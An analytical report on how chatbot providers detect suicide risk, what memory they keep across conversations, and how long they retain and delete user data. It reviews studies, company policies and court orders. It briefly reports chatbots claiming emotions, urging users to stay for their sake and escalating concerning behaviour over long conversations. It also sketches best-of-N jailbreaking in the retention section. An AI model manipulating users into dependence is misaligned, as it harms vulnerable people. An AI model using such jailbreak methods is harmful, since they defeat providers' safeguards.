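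Guégain and Coignion found that compressing models from 4 bits to 2 roughly halved their accuracy on general tests and did not reliably save energy. For most phones, providers should probably not go below about 4 bits.

### Old phones, shared phones and the off switch

These demands exclude many people. Menta needs 3 GB of free memory, and the phone in the test had 8 GB in total. In Guégain and Coignion's study, an iPhone 14 could not finish running a 4-billion-parameter model stored at 6 bits. A provider that offers detection only on new phones would leave out users who cannot afford one. It would probably need a server-side detector as a fallback, which would give those users less privacy.

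Updates also take longer to reach users. If a provider discovers that its detector misses a new slang term for suicide, it can correct a server-side model for everyone the same day. A correction to a local model reaches each user only when their phone installs it. Abelson, Anderson and colleagues noted in *Bugs in our Pockets* (2021) that many Android manufacturers stop fixing phones they no longer sell. An app can update its own detector without a new version of Android, but only while the app still supports the phone.

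Users can also switch a local detector off, as they can with Sensitive Content Warning. On a child's device, the parent controls Communication Safety in the Screen Time settings, which Apple says may require a passcode. An off switch respects the user's choice, but some of the people a provider most wants to reach will use it, perhaps because they don't believe the detection is private. IBTimes UK's *'Apple Are Watching'* reported in May 2026 that users were shocked when FaceTime paused a call after detecting possible nudity, although the detection happens entirely on the phone. If people take a local warning as proof that someone is watching, keeping the label on the device will not by itself make them more candid.

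On a shared phone, someone other than the user may see the banner. A controlling partner who picks up the device could infer from a helpline message that the user may be in distress, even though the provider never learned this. The app can reduce this risk by removing the banner when the user leaves the conversation and keeping it out of the phone's notifications.

### Whether a local detector would stay private

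The most serious objection to local detection comes from a dispute over client-side scanning, in which software on a phone searches the owner's content and reports what it finds. In August 2021 Apple announced a plan to look for known images of child sexual abuse. The phone would compute a fingerprint of each photo about to be uploaded to iCloud and compare it with fingerprints supplied by child-safety organisations in at least two jurisdictions. Once about thirty photos matched, Apple's servers could access low-resolution copies, and a human reviewer would check them before any report. Apple later abandoned the plan.

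Abelson and 13 other security researchers argued that even this careful design was unsafe. Once a company has put a scanner on every phone, only its policy limits what the scanner looks for. A government could demand that the company add photos of protesters to the list or lower the threshold of thirty, and either would be a small technical change. They pointed out that Apple had given way to pressure from China over where it stored users' data and from Russia over a voting app. On this view, a suicide detector is dangerous even if it reports nothing, because a later update could make it send reports.

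Abelson and colleagues say that their analysis applies no matter whom the scanner notifies, and they include systems that only ask the user to reconsider. That would cover a detector that alerts only the user, though such a detector could be seen as a different kind of software. They draw a similar line themselves when they contrast scanning with antivirus programs, which work for the phone's owner.

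That overstates what such a detector does now. If no result leaves the phone, the provider has no file of results for police to demand or thieves to steal. Much of the distrust of Apple's plan arose because nobody could lawfully publish the images it was meant to find, so outsiders could not check the list. But a provider could publish a suicide detector in full, as long as the model did not reveal the private messages used to train it.

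The objection is stronger as a prediction. Communication Safety began with still images in Messages, then added video and other apps, and now also detects gore and violence in FaceTime video messages. In December 2025, MacRumors' *Apple Child Safety Features* relayed a Financial Times report that the UK government wanted phones to block nude images by default unless users proved that they were adults. Neither involved the phone reporting anyone. So far, existing detectors have widened in scope and drawn government attention, but they have not started reporting users to others.

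The safeguards against the detector sending its results off the device are also fairly weak. Apple's *Detecting nudity in media and providing intervention options* forbids app developers to do this, which is useful, but the rule doesn't bind Apple itself. Google publishes transparency logs for SafetyCore that let outsiders check that a phone has the same software as everyone else's, which can reveal a change but not prevent it.

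The added danger from a reporting update depends on where the chatbot runs. If it runs in the cloud, a government that wants a list of suicidal users can already order the provider to scan the text on its servers, so a detector confined to the chat app would expose little more. The danger is much greater if the chatbot runs on the phone, because the conversation could then leave the phone only through the detector. It is greater still if the detector is part of the operating system and can read notes and messages in other apps. A provider can reduce the risk by letting the detector read only the chat.

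Outsiders can also test a local chatbot more easily. They can disconnect the phone, confirm that the detector still works, and check that the app sends nothing when the phone reconnects. With a cloud chatbot, every message produces encrypted traffic, and the app could include a one-bit label in it without anyone noticing. Users would need to inspect the app's code, or rely on someone who had, to rule this out.

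People who want to help might also demand an outward alert. If a teenager dismissed a banner and then died, many would ask why the app had not told a parent. Apple's first plan for Communication Safety in 2021 would have let parents of children under 13 receive such alerts, but the released version let the child decide whether to tell anyone. Abelson and colleagues warn that most threats to children come from people they know, including their families, so an alert could reach the person a child is afraid of. Keeping the alert private avoids that harm, but sometimes the detector will correctly identify someone in danger and nobody else will find out.

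## Carrying risk information from one conversation to the next

A detector that retains nothing between conversations will miss risk that shows only across several of them. Suppose a user writes on Monday that their family would be better off without them, and on Thursday opens a new chat to ask whether a common painkiller is dangerous in large amounts. Parents of toddlers ask the same thing, so a low risk score is correct for Thursday's chat on its own. The system can connect the two chats only if it keeps some information from Monday.

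*Beyond Simulations* (Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2026) describes a real case from an audit of 20,000 sessions with Ash, a chatbot built for mental health support. One user had explained a private code in which symbols stood for things like suicidal thoughts and colours for how close they were to acting, with red meaning "about to do it". When the user later wrote only in the code, Ash's safety classifier did not flag the messages. A better classifier would not have helped if it read only the coded messages.

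Memory of a user's other sessions can also change how a single session looks. Clinicians found three self-harm sessions in which Ash did not provide crisis resources, and the audit counted all three as failures. But one of those users had received crisis resources a week earlier and received them again three days later, and Ash recommended a helpline to a second user two sessions later.

### How much context helps

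The most detailed evidence on context comes from group chats rather than chatbots. In *SuiChat-CN*, Wang, Yu and colleagues (2026) collected messages from 20 public Chinese Telegram groups about suicide. They searched for messages containing warning words, added the messages around each one, and sorted the 13,312 segments into six risk categories. In one segment, a user wrote about dying and suicide, but a friend's reply showed that this was frustration at losing a game. In another, a user mentioned only "salt" and "leave", which in context meant drugs and death. More than a third of the high-risk segments contained only indirect expressions like these.

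To measure the value of context, the researchers gave language models either the whole segment or only the suspicious message. Of the 21 models in their main comparison, 18 did worse with the message alone, but the median loss in F1 was only 0.03. GPT-5 fell from 0.720 to 0.692, while Qwen3-32B rose from 0.625 to 0.679. Wang and colleagues call context essential, which seems too strong for these results. Context mattered more after models were trained on the task, apparently because a model has to learn how to use the surrounding messages. After training, Qwen3-32B scored 0.842 with context and 0.749 without.

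Wang and colleagues also tested eight models on the first 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% of each segment, and on the whole segment. The models recognised harmless segments early. They needed more text to recognise depressive feelings and suicidal thoughts, and identified most suicide attempts only when given most of the conversation. The researchers conclude that urgent signs often arrive late and that early warning requires continuous monitoring.

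This result may come partly from how they built the segments. Each one extends both backwards and forwards from the suspicious message that prompted the search, so the first 30% will often leave that message out. Detection may have depended on that message rather than on a build-up of faint clues. The full segments also include later replies, which a detector working live would not yet have.

More importantly, each segment covers about an hour at most, and the dataset has no long-term history of any user. The study therefore supports reading the whole current conversation, but it does not show how much a detector gains by remembering earlier ones. The main evidence on that question comes from OpenAI itself.

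### OpenAI's safety summaries

OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (May 2026) announced safety summaries, which are short notes for rare, high-risk situations involving suicide, self-harm or harm to others. A model trained for safety reasoning writes the notes, and ChatGPT uses them only when they are relevant to a serious safety concern. It may then try to calm the situation, refuse to give dangerous details or suggest something safer.

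OpenAI has not published an example note or the exact trigger for writing one. Psychiatrists and psychologists helped the company decide when to create a note, how much earlier context might be relevant and how long the model should consider that context. In the painkiller example, a note might record that on Monday the user said their family would be better off without them. On Thursday, ChatGPT might then leave out any figures and ask how the user is doing.

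The announcement reports these improvements in how often the model gave the intended safe response:

| Test | Suicide and self-harm | Harm to others |
|---|---|---|
| Within one long conversation | 50% | 16% |
| Across several conversations (GPT-5.5 Instant) | 39% | 52% |

These are internal tests on deliberately hard cases, so they do not show how often the notes help in ordinary use. OpenAI also does not report the starting rates of safe responses. If the percentages are relative, a rise from 20% to 30% and a rise from 60% to 90% would both count as a 50% improvement, though the first system would still fail in 70% of these cases.

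The results also do not isolate the effect of the notes. OpenAI trained ChatGPT to use context more carefully at the same time, and within a single conversation the model can read the earlier messages without a note. A more useful test would give the newly trained model the same later chat with and without the note.

In more than 4,000 evaluations, the notes scored an average of 4.93 out of 5 for safety relevance and 4.34 for factual accuracy. OpenAI does not say who or what scored them. The accuracy average could mean that most notes contain a small error or, if the scale starts at 1, that about one note in six is entirely wrong and the rest are perfect. These possibilities would have very different consequences, because an error in a note also affects later chats. If a note attributed a character's suicidal thoughts to the novelist who created the character, the chatbot could treat the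 novelist with unexplained caution for as long as the note lasted.

OpenAI found no meaningful user preference between everyday replies written with and without the notes. That is reassuring for everyday use, but it does not show how someone in distress experiences a chatbot that already has information about their risk. The model that Judd and colleagues tested became less inviting as users disclosed more risk. A note could make a chatbot less inviting from the start of a new chat, before the user has disclosed anything in it. OpenAI's training may well prevent this, but the published results do not show whether it does.

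### What users can see and delete

Users appear to have no direct control over these notes. OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* explains how to review, correct and delete what the chatbot remembers for personalisation, but it describes safety uses of context as separate, and turning off Memory does not disable them. According to OpenAI's *Temporary chat in ChatGPT*, the company may still use information from earlier conversations for limited safety purposes in a temporary chat, even with personalisation off.

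Neither help page describes a way to read or delete a safety summary. OpenAI's *Exporting your ChatGPT history and data* lists the chat history and "other relevant account data" as part of the download, but does not mention safety summaries. It is also unclear whether deleting a chat deletes a safety summary written from it, though a saved memory does remain after the chat it came from is deleted.

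The announcement gives no retention period beyond "a limited time". A user in Europe could try a formal request, because OpenAI's *Europe privacy policy* (2026) recognises rights to see and delete personal data, and to object when the company relies on its legitimate interests. But the policy also lets OpenAI keep some data longer for safety reasons, so the outcome is hard to predict.

A plausible reason for not offering an off switch is that someone planning to hurt another person would use it. That reason is much weaker for a user who is a danger only to themselves, and it doesn't justify preventing such a user from reading and correcting the note. Seeing the note might upset some people, but so might discovering later that it existed.

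### A score that fades

A provider could carry forward much less than a sentence. As an illustration (no provider described here works this way), suppose that the detector gives each conversation a signal between 0 and 1, and the system keeps one running score, *s*, for each user:

s = new signal + old s × 2^(−days/3)

Here "days" is the time since the last update, so the old score halves every three days. Suppose that the threshold for acting is 0.65 and that a user has three mildly worrying conversations, followed by nearly two weeks of nothing:

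| Day | New signal | Carried over | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.4 |
| 3 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| 6 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| 18 | 0 | 0.04 | 0.04 |

No single conversation comes near the threshold, but the score crosses it on day 6. The system stores only the score and the date of its last update. It could delete both when the score drops below 0.05, which in this case takes less than 12 days.

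Three mild conversations can produce the same score of 0.7 as one more serious conversation, so the chatbot cannot tell from the score what happened. It could still respond to the score with a gentler tone or a helpline banner, but it would need more detail, such as a note about Monday's remark, to recognize why the painkiller question matters.

Frequent weak signals can also raise the score more than occasional stronger ones. A user with a signal of 0.4 once a week would never score above about 0.5, however many months it continued. A crime writer whose work produced a signal of only 0.15 every day would cross the threshold on the tenth day. The three-day half-life is arbitrary, and a provider would need clinical evidence to choose a better one. Fading makes silence look like recovery, although someone who stops writing may be getting worse.

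Requiring repeated flags before storing a note does protect against isolated errors, which are common even for a good detector. In a random sample of 600 Ash sessions studied by Stamatis and colleagues, a language model flagged 11 as involving suicide or self-harm, and clinicians confirmed six. If each flag had produced a stored note, five of the 11 notes would have been mistaken.

Some rules would require even less memory than the fading score. The California Board of Behavioral Sciences' *Bill Analysis* (2026) describes a bill that would impose a pause after two credible crisis expressions within 72 hours. To apply this rule, a system would only have to remember when the last such expression occurred.

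### Recording what the chatbot did

To monitor for growing dependence, a provider could record the chatbot's behaviour instead of the user's state. *Measuring Risk, Not Harm* (Akpinar, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes detectors for eight things a chatbot might do, such as claiming to have emotions, asking the user to stay for the chatbot's sake, or presenting itself as better than human company. A lightweight classifier screens each reply, and a language model checks only the replies the classifier flags. On replies labelled by a person, this combination had a precision of 0.86 and a recall of 0.76.

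The researchers argue that one affectionate reply may be harmless while a long run of them may not be. When they applied the detectors to conversations from earlier research on delusions, flagged behaviours persisted from one reply to the next far more often than expected by chance. Similarly, *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* (2026) found that chatbots' behaviour became more concerning over the course of 810 simulated conversations. It worsened earlier and faster when the simulated user sought to depend on the chatbot or to have their experiences glorified.

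Monitoring the chatbot's behaviour avoids labelling anyone as lonely or suicidal. It works poorly for suicide risk, though, because a chatbot can do nothing wrong while the user gets worse. It can also produce personal data. If the provider counts how often the chatbot told each user it would miss them, the count reveals something about that user's attachment. A provider that only wants to correct its model can keep the counts by model version instead of by account.

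### Where to keep the note

A note or score has to survive between chats, either with the provider or with the user.

| Place | Who can read it between chats | What happens on a new device | Who can delete it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provider's server | The provider, and anyone who breaks in or has a court order | It is available at once | The provider, and the user if the provider allows it |
| User's device | Anyone who can unlock and search the device | It is missing unless the app copies it across | The user |
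| Provider's server, encrypted under the user's key | Only someone who has the key | It needs the key | Either, and losing the key has the same effect |

The server is the most convenient place to store these notes, and the only one where the provider can be sure of enforcing an expiry date. But the provider then has a collection of notes about people in crisis.

Keeping the note on the device removes that collection. A cloud chatbot still has to read the note, so the app would send it with the new message, and the server would have to discard it after replying. The server would also have to write the note, unless the phone could run a good enough model. The fading score suits the device better because a local detector can update it and show a banner without sending anything.

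A user who changes phones would lose the note, and one who uses both a phone and a laptop might have half the history on each. Users could also delete the note at any time. That may be an acceptable tradeoff for candour when the risk is self-harm, but when the risk is harm to others, it lets the people with the most to hide erase the record. This suggests that a provider should use different storage designs for the two risks.

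The server can store the note encrypted under the user's key, which the user's device supplies when a chat begins. A thief who copied the database would be unable to read the note. The protection is weaker while the server composes a reply, because the note is decrypted there. According to OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), the company is testing a related arrangement for business customers, Private Safety Processing, in which the customer can hold the keys.

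The usual drawback of user-held keys is that people lose them. OpenAI's *Using locked chats in ChatGPT* describes a feature that is not end-to-end encrypted but has the same weakness, because resetting the PIN permanently deletes every locked chat. Losing a safety note that was due to expire in a few days would matter much less than losing years of conversations, so short-lived notes are unusually good candidates for encryption with user-held keys.

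### Whether a temporary note is a profile

OpenAI distinguishes safety summaries from profiles. It describes them as narrow, factual and temporary, and says they are not intended for general personalisation or long-term memory. The distinction has some merit, since most users will presumably never have a summary. If a user keeps their chat history, the provider also already stores the full conversation, so a two-line note adds little that a determined reader could not find there.

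But the notes' rarity also makes them more revealing, because OpenAI writes them only in high-risk cases. Someone who stole a list of the accounts with notes, but not the notes themselves, would know which users a model had connected with suicide, self-harm or violence.

Expiry also protects people unequally, and the users with the most to lose from a leak would benefit least from it. A note about one bad week disappears, but someone in distress every few weeks may get a new note before the old one expires, and so have one on file almost continuously. The fading score has the same problem.

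Limiting notes to facts helps, though less than it might seem. The 18 May version of OpenAI's *US privacy policy* (2026) stated that the company does not process sensitive data to infer characteristics about users. A note that the user "said their family would be better off without them" draws no conclusion, but a model has to decide that the remark deserves a note, and that decision is already a judgement about the user. The notes may also come to cover more subjects, since OpenAI says it may explore similar methods for biological and cyber risks.

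OpenAI does not say whether any employee can look up a safety summary by account number, which is the test this report used earlier for a profile. But ChatGPT has to find the right summary when the user returns, so the company must have some way of linking it to the account. On balance, a note like this on the provider's server is a profile, though a small, short-lived one. A fading score on the server is also a profile, as was Samaritans Radar's running count of flags.

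A profile can still be worth keeping, because a person who asks about painkillers on Thursday may be much safer if ChatGPT remembers what they said on Monday. But even a note described as temporary needs a published expiry date and a way for the user to read and correct it, and OpenAI has announced neither. If the note stayed on the user's device and the server discarded its copy after each reply, employees would have no note on the server to look up.

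## Retention limits and deletion

Besides safety notes, a provider stores other data that need an expiry date. Two rules help set those dates. Data minimisation means keeping only what a stated purpose needs, and storage limitation means keeping it in identifiable form only while that purpose lasts. EU data protection law requires both, but engineers anywhere can use them. Someone has to write down what each database field is for and set its deletion date based on that purpose.

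After the helpline banner appears on Claude.ai, it cannot reappear for two hours. To enforce this pause, the system needs to store only the time it last showed the banner, not the message or the risk score, and it can delete that time when the pause ends.

These rules are only as strict as the stated purpose. Google sets its retention periods according to why it collected each type of data. For example, it may keep the width and height of a user's browser for up to nine months so that its services display properly on different devices. Displaying a page requires those numbers only while the page is open, so nine months makes sense only if Google also wants to study which devices people use. A chatbot provider that gave "improving safety" as its purpose for keeping suicide-risk scores could similarly justify almost any retention period.

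### Why one deadline does not fit everything

Suppose a provider deletes everything after 30 days. That is far too long for a score that only had to shape one reply. It may be too short for the record of a call to the police, if the user complains three months later that the call was a mistake. A more sensible set of deadlines might look like this:

| Class of data | Purpose | When the provider can delete it |
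|---|---|---|
| Conversation text | Letting the user return to it | When the user deletes it, or after a long period without use |
| Derived label | Choosing the next reply | After the reply |
| Escalation record | Showing what the provider told someone outside the chat, and why | Once the time for complaints and legal claims has passed |
| Totals | Learning about users in general | Possibly never, if they reveal nothing about any individual |
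| Backups | Recovering from a disaster | When newer backups replace them |

Nobody can check whether a label was right once the text it came from has been deleted. This can happen under the retention periods in Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?*. When automated systems flag a chat as breaking its usage policy, Anthropic may keep the text for up to two years and the classification scores for up to seven. It presumably keeps the scores longer to recognise repeat offenders, which is a fair aim with fraud. Anthropic does not say whether the same periods apply to the classifier that triggers the helpline banner. But a novelist's question about methods of suicide could plausibly set off both systems, and after two years there might be no text left to show that the score was a mistake.

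### What the large providers do

When a deletion deadline starts matters as much as how long it is. According to OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT*, the company schedules a chat for permanent deletion within 30 days of the user deleting it, so chats the user never deletes have no deadline. Gemini's deadline runs without any action by the user, and Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* states that users can change it.

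| | OpenAI (ChatGPT) | Anthropic (Claude) | Google (Gemini) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | Until the user deletes it | Until the user deletes it | 18 months by default, or 3 months, 36 months or no limit |
| After the user deletes it | Up to 30 days | Up to 30 days | Usually about two months, and up to six in backups |
| Temporary chat | Up to 30 days | No separate period in its retention guide | 72 hours |
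| Flagged or reviewed chat | Longer if OpenAI bans the content or account, with no fixed period | Text up to 2 years, scores up to 7 | Up to 3 years if a human reviewer has seen it |
| Copies for training or feedback | Deletion does not reach de-identified copies | Up to 5 years | Up to 3 years for feedback |

OpenAI keeps temporary chats for up to 30 days and gives safety as the reason. Google keeps them for 72 hours, also partly for safety. OpenAI's longer limit is therefore a choice rather than a technical necessity, although the two companies may be looking for different things.

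Some of the exceptions could surprise a user in distress. If someone has turned off Gemini's activity storage and then sends feedback about a bad reply, Google also collects the last 24 hours of their chats. It can keep reviewed feedback and the chats sent with it for up to three years, disconnected from the account. If a user complains about how Gemini handled a crisis, Google could therefore keep the conversation for up to three years instead of three days. In ChatGPT, a file saved to the user's library stays there after the user deletes the chat, so someone who uploaded a diary may have to delete it separately.

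Until a person deletes their Google account, Google also keeps information about how often they use Gemini. A user could erase every conversation and Google would still have the data most useful for detecting growing dependence.

### Deleting data by destroying a key

Deletion takes weeks partly because of how large systems store data. Google Cloud, which hosts other companies' data, said in 2024 that it aims to mark data for deletion within 24 hours and may then hold it for up to 30 days in case someone deleted it by accident. Deleted entries sit inside large tables that take a lot of computing to rewrite, so the software reclaims the space at regular intervals. Clearing the active systems takes about two months in total, and clearing backups can take six months. Each backup is a snapshot of a whole system, and Google waits for the snapshot to expire instead of removing one customer's data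 from it. A safety note with a three-day limit could remain in such a backup for months after the chatbot had stopped using it.

A provider can delete data without waiting by destroying its encryption key. The provider encrypts the data before storing it and keeps the key somewhere else. Destroying every copy of the key makes whatever remains on disks and in backups unreadable. The July 2025 draft of NIST's *Guidelines for Media Sanitization*, the US standards institute's advice on erasing data, calls this cryptographic erase. It typically takes a fraction of a second. According to the draft, it may also be the only workable method for cloud storage, because the owner of the data has no direct access to the disks.

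A provider could enforce the expiry of safety notes by encrypting each day's notes under a new key and destroying that key three days later. If all users shared the day's key, destroying it early would not erase only one person's notes. The provider could solve this by encrypting each note twice, first under a key for the user and then under the key for the day. Destroying either key would make the note unreadable.

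The method fails if a copy of the key survives. NIST advises against relying on it when a key may exist elsewhere, such as in a backup, or when someone stored sensitive data before turning on encryption. A nightly backup that included the keys would defeat the method, possibly without anyone noticing. The method also doesn't erase anything that has left the encrypted store, such as a message in an error log, a reviewer's spreadsheet or a hospital's note of a referral. Nor does it remove data from trained models. Anthropic tells users who turn off training that their data will remain in models it has already trained.

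Deleting data can also create a new record. OpenAI keeps an audit record of each request to erase personal data to verify that it complied. This is reasonable as long as the record identifies the request without describing what the user wanted to erase.

### Zero data retention and Anthropic's 30 days

A service that stores nothing has little need for retention limits or deletion procedures, but OpenAI and Anthropic offer zero data retention only to eligible business customers. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* notes that OpenAI's version does not apply to Free, Go, Plus or Pro accounts, so most people who confide in ChatGPT about their own lives cannot get it.

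Even under zero retention, OpenAI keeps images flagged as possible child sexual abuse material for staff to review, because the law requires it to report apparent cases. OpenAI mentions no similar exception for text about suicide.

When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 in June 2026, organisations that had used Claude without data retention had to accept 30 days of it to use the new models. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* explains that some attacks become visible only across many requests. In "best-of-N jailbreaking", for example, an attacker sends hundreds of slightly different versions of a prompt, hoping one gets past the model's safeguards. Espionage and extortion campaigns may also look harmless one request at a time. By default no employee can read the stored conversations. A small group of approved reviewers can open them in certain cases,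 such as when an automated system flags something, and a tamper-proof log records each access.

Many customers found these terms hard to accept. *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* (Willing, 2026) reports that companies such as Microsoft restricted their internal use of the models. In September Anthropic responded with *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, which announced a system that lets a business keep the monitoring data in its own cloud account. Anthropic's software searches the data there for patterns and sends any flags to the customer's staff. OpenAI's Private Safety Processing has a similar purpose.

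Willing's title overstates the change. Anthropic's *Covered Models* still lists a 30-day minimum retention period as the default for every Fable and Mythos model released since June. Until the new system is ready, eligible businesses can use the Fable models with zero retention, but not the Mythos models.

In its September announcement, Anthropic argued that analysing each interaction separately and discarding it at once is not enough to catch sophisticated misuse. This would be a serious objection to ephemeral processing if it were also true of suicide risk, but the need for retained text in cybersecurity is weak evidence that wellbeing monitoring needs it too. Attackers deliberately split their work across sessions and accounts, and an analyst may not know in advance what pattern to look for. Most people in distress are not trying to evade a detector, and the provider knows roughly what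 signs it wants. Earlier conversations still matter, since a remark on Monday can change the meaning of a question on Thursday, but a fading score or a short note can preserve much of that information without a month of transcripts. Either would have missed some cases, including the Ash user's private code.

### When a court overrides the deadline

A lawsuit can prevent a company from keeping its promise to delete chats. The New York Times obtained a court order that forced OpenAI to keep even deleted chats. The Decoder reported that the newspaper and other publishers, who were suing over copyright, had accused OpenAI of destroying evidence through automatic deletion. The order, dated 13 May 2025, also covered temporary chats and the outputs of paying API customers, according to Willison's *OpenAI slams court order to save all ChatGPT logs, including deleted chats*.

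OpenAI listed Free, Plus, Pro and Team accounts as affected, along with API customers without zero retention. Users were affected whether or not they had any connection to the lawsuit. OpenAI stored the data separately, under the control of a small legal and security team.

OpenAI's duty to keep new chats ended in late September, after about four and a half months, under the US District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI's Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025). OpenAI still had to keep what it had already preserved, except for requests from the European Economic Area, Switzerland or the UK. It also had to keep preserving the logs of accounts linked to nearly 90 web domains the publishers had named, wherever the requests came from.

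It is unclear what later became of the preserved chats. In October 2025 OpenAI said it would not hand them over "at this time". OpenAI's *Reporting the facts about the New York Times' lawsuit* says the Times first demanded 1.4 billion conversations, and the company eventually complied with an order to provide 20 million, after a process meant to remove or mask private information. In March 2026 the judge ordered OpenAI to produce 88 million more logs, from before it installed a filter against reproducing protected text, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026). Neither account links these chats, which users wrote in private, to the preserved set.

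The preserved data goes back to April, although the judge made the order in mid-May. This is probably because OpenAI gave itself up to a month to permanently delete a chat, so one that a user deleted in mid-April could still have existed when the order arrived. A retention limit therefore also determines how far back an order can apply. If OpenAI had kept temporary chats for 72 hours, as Google does, the order would have covered three days of earlier temporary chats instead of up to a month.

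Data that a provider never stores is safer still, which is why the order did not affect customers with zero retention. The order also excluded ChatGPT Enterprise customers, but only because the court clarified this at a hearing on 27 May. OpenAI did store their chats, and a different judge might have included them. For the same reason, discarding a risk score after the reply is safer than storing it for even a week. A court or legislature could still require a provider to start recording scores, but it could not recover those already discarded.

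### Evidence that an injured user may need

Deletion can also destroy evidence of harm. Lawsuits over a child's death often rely on chat logs, so a parent who sues could make the same accusation as the publishers, with far more at stake. A short deadline also benefits a company that expects to be sued, so users have some reason to ask whether the deadline is meant to protect them or the company.

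This problem is smallest for ordinary saved chats, which remain until someone deletes them, and greater for temporary chats and derived labels. Suppose that a detector gave a user's last messages a very high score and the chatbot carried on as usual. The score would be strong evidence that the provider's system had detected the danger. If the provider had deleted the score, an expert could rerun the detector only if the transcript and that version of the detector had both been kept. Providers have little privacy reason to delete old versions of a detector, because these contain no user data unless the model memorised private messages during training.

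Under US Federal Rule of Civil Procedure 37(e), a court can penalise a party that fails to take reasonable steps to keep electronic evidence for a lawsuit it should have expected. This allows a narrower approach than preserving everyone's chats. A provider that learns of a user's death can suspend deletion for that account only.

A hold on deletion cannot recover chats that have already been deleted, and a grieving family may take more than 30 days to learn that temporary chats existed. Keeping escalation records for several years would help when the provider alerted someone, but not when the family's complaint is that it alerted nobody.

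## Summarising usage by clustering conversations

A provider that only wants to know how users in general are doing doesn't need to keep information about individuals once it has counted them. But it has to analyse the conversations first, and letting staff read millions of private chats would defeat the purpose. Anthropic uses its own models to read them instead. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that turns a large sample of chats into short descriptions of what many people were doing. Anthropic now calls the system Anthropic Insights, and OpenAI, Microsoft and Google have built comparable tools.

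### From a chat to a cluster

Clio takes a random sample of conversations, and a small model answers a question about each one, such as what the user wants from the assistant, in at most two sentences. The model is instructed to leave out names, places, contact details and all other proper nouns. If a user told Claude late at night that they hadn't slept since their divorce and had nobody else to talk to, and that conversation was sampled, the model might write that the user wants emotional support after a divorce.

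Software converts each summary into a list of 768 numbers, so that summaries with similar meanings get similar numbers. K-means, a standard algorithm, then groups the summaries into clusters, sometimes thousands of them. Clio drops any cluster that contains too few conversations or too few separate accounts. For each remaining cluster, a larger model writes a name and a two-sentence description based on 50 of its summaries, plus 50 from just outside the cluster for contrast. Another model grades each description from 1 (identifies an individual) to 5 (identifies nobody), and Clio removes descriptions that reveal private information. Analysts see the remaining descriptions and how many conversations each one covers.

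This is cheap. Tamkin and colleagues estimated that a run on 100,000 conversations cost about $49.

They also used the grading model, which had been right on 98% of 1,237 test examples, to measure how much private information survived each step. In a test on 5,000 conversations, about 10% of the raw chats contained private information, compared with 1.5% of the summaries and none of the cluster descriptions. To check accuracy, they ran Clio on 19,476 invented chats with known topics, and it assigned 94% to the right topic. On invented chats about harmful subjects, it assigned 84% correctly.

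Staff still had to read some real conversations to check the summaries' accuracy. They compared 200 chats with their summaries and judged 96% of the summaries accurate. Anthropic's safety systems had flagged half of those chats. Clio also requires the provider to store the chats at least until the run is over. The summaries are derived labels for individual conversations, so a provider should delete them once the clusters exist.

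### Research runs and safety runs

Not all Clio runs are aggregate-only. Anthropic's *How does Clio analyze usage patterns while protecting user data?* explains that research runs give employees no access to raw conversations. The company also uses a version for safety, which lets a small number of authorised staff link results to individual accounts. According to Tamkin and colleagues, safety runs leave out the minimum cluster sizes and the final audit.

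These omissions make sense for the abuse Anthropic was looking for. In one case, Clio found many accounts asking for search keywords on the same topic. Each chat looked harmless, but together they revealed a network of automated accounts producing spam, which Anthropic then banned. A minimum cluster size could hide a smaller network, and Anthropic would not know which accounts to ban if the results were anonymous.

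For wellbeing, the difference is between learning that some users are lonely after a divorce and getting a list of their accounts. The safety cases that Tamkin and colleagues describe involve spam, explicit content, reselling and elections, not users in distress. But they also had a model score chats for safety concerns from 1 to 5, and its instructions listed potential self-harm as an example of a 4, "Likely needs review". Listing distressed users would therefore take little new engineering. A provider that promises aggregate-only monitoring should say which runs the promise covers.

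### What people bring to Claude

Anthropic's *How people use Claude for support, advice, and companionship* (2025) used Clio to study emotional conversations. The researchers started with about 4.5 million chats from two weeks in April 2025 and removed those in which the user mainly wanted something written, such as a story or a blog post. A model then picked out "affective" conversations, in which people sought support such as personal advice, coaching, counselling or company.

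Affective conversations made up 2.9% of the total, or 131,484. Companionship and roleplay together accounted for less than 0.5%. Most affective conversations involved advice or coaching, but people who came for company often described persistent loneliness or existential dread. Some long counselling conversations turned into companionship, although the user had not come for company.

The 2.9% figure for affective conversations depends on how often the model mislabelled ordinary chats, a problem that also affects OpenAI's estimate of suicide risk. If the model labelled 1% of ordinary chats as affective, about a third of the 2.9% would be errors. Anthropic's *Appendix to “How People Use Claude for Support, Advice, and Companionship”* (2025) reports that people and Claude agreed on the type of conversation 84.3% of the time. But this check used only 100 chats, too few to reveal a 1% error rate,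 and all came from users who had chosen to share them.

Claude resisted something the user said or asked for in fewer than 10% of supportive conversations, usually to protect the user. In longer chats, users' tone was slightly more positive in the last three messages than in the first three. The researchers call the absence of clear negative spirals reassuring, but note that people may simply state their problem first and discuss it more neutrally later.

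A more serious problem with using tone to measure wellbeing is that the tone classifier was instructed to ignore what the user was talking about. Its instructions gave "I feel such peace thinking about death" as an example of a positive message. A suicidal user who grew calmer about dying would therefore count as an improvement. Such cases may be rare among the 131,484 conversations, but they make the measure unsuitable for judging whether Claude helps people in crisis.

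The study also provided little evidence about dependence. Anthropic did not analyse individual users or follow anyone over time, and the sample contained at most 1.15 conversations per user in each category. This low ratio kept a few heavy users from dominating the results, but it also hid how heavily they used the chatbot.

### Following the same users over time

OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab had already tried to find those heavy users. In *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025) ran automated classifiers on more than 3 million conversations without anyone reading them. Five broad classifiers checked for signs such as loneliness or dependence. If one flagged a conversation, narrower classifiers checked for specific behaviours, such as the user preferring the chatbot to people or the chatbot using a pet name.

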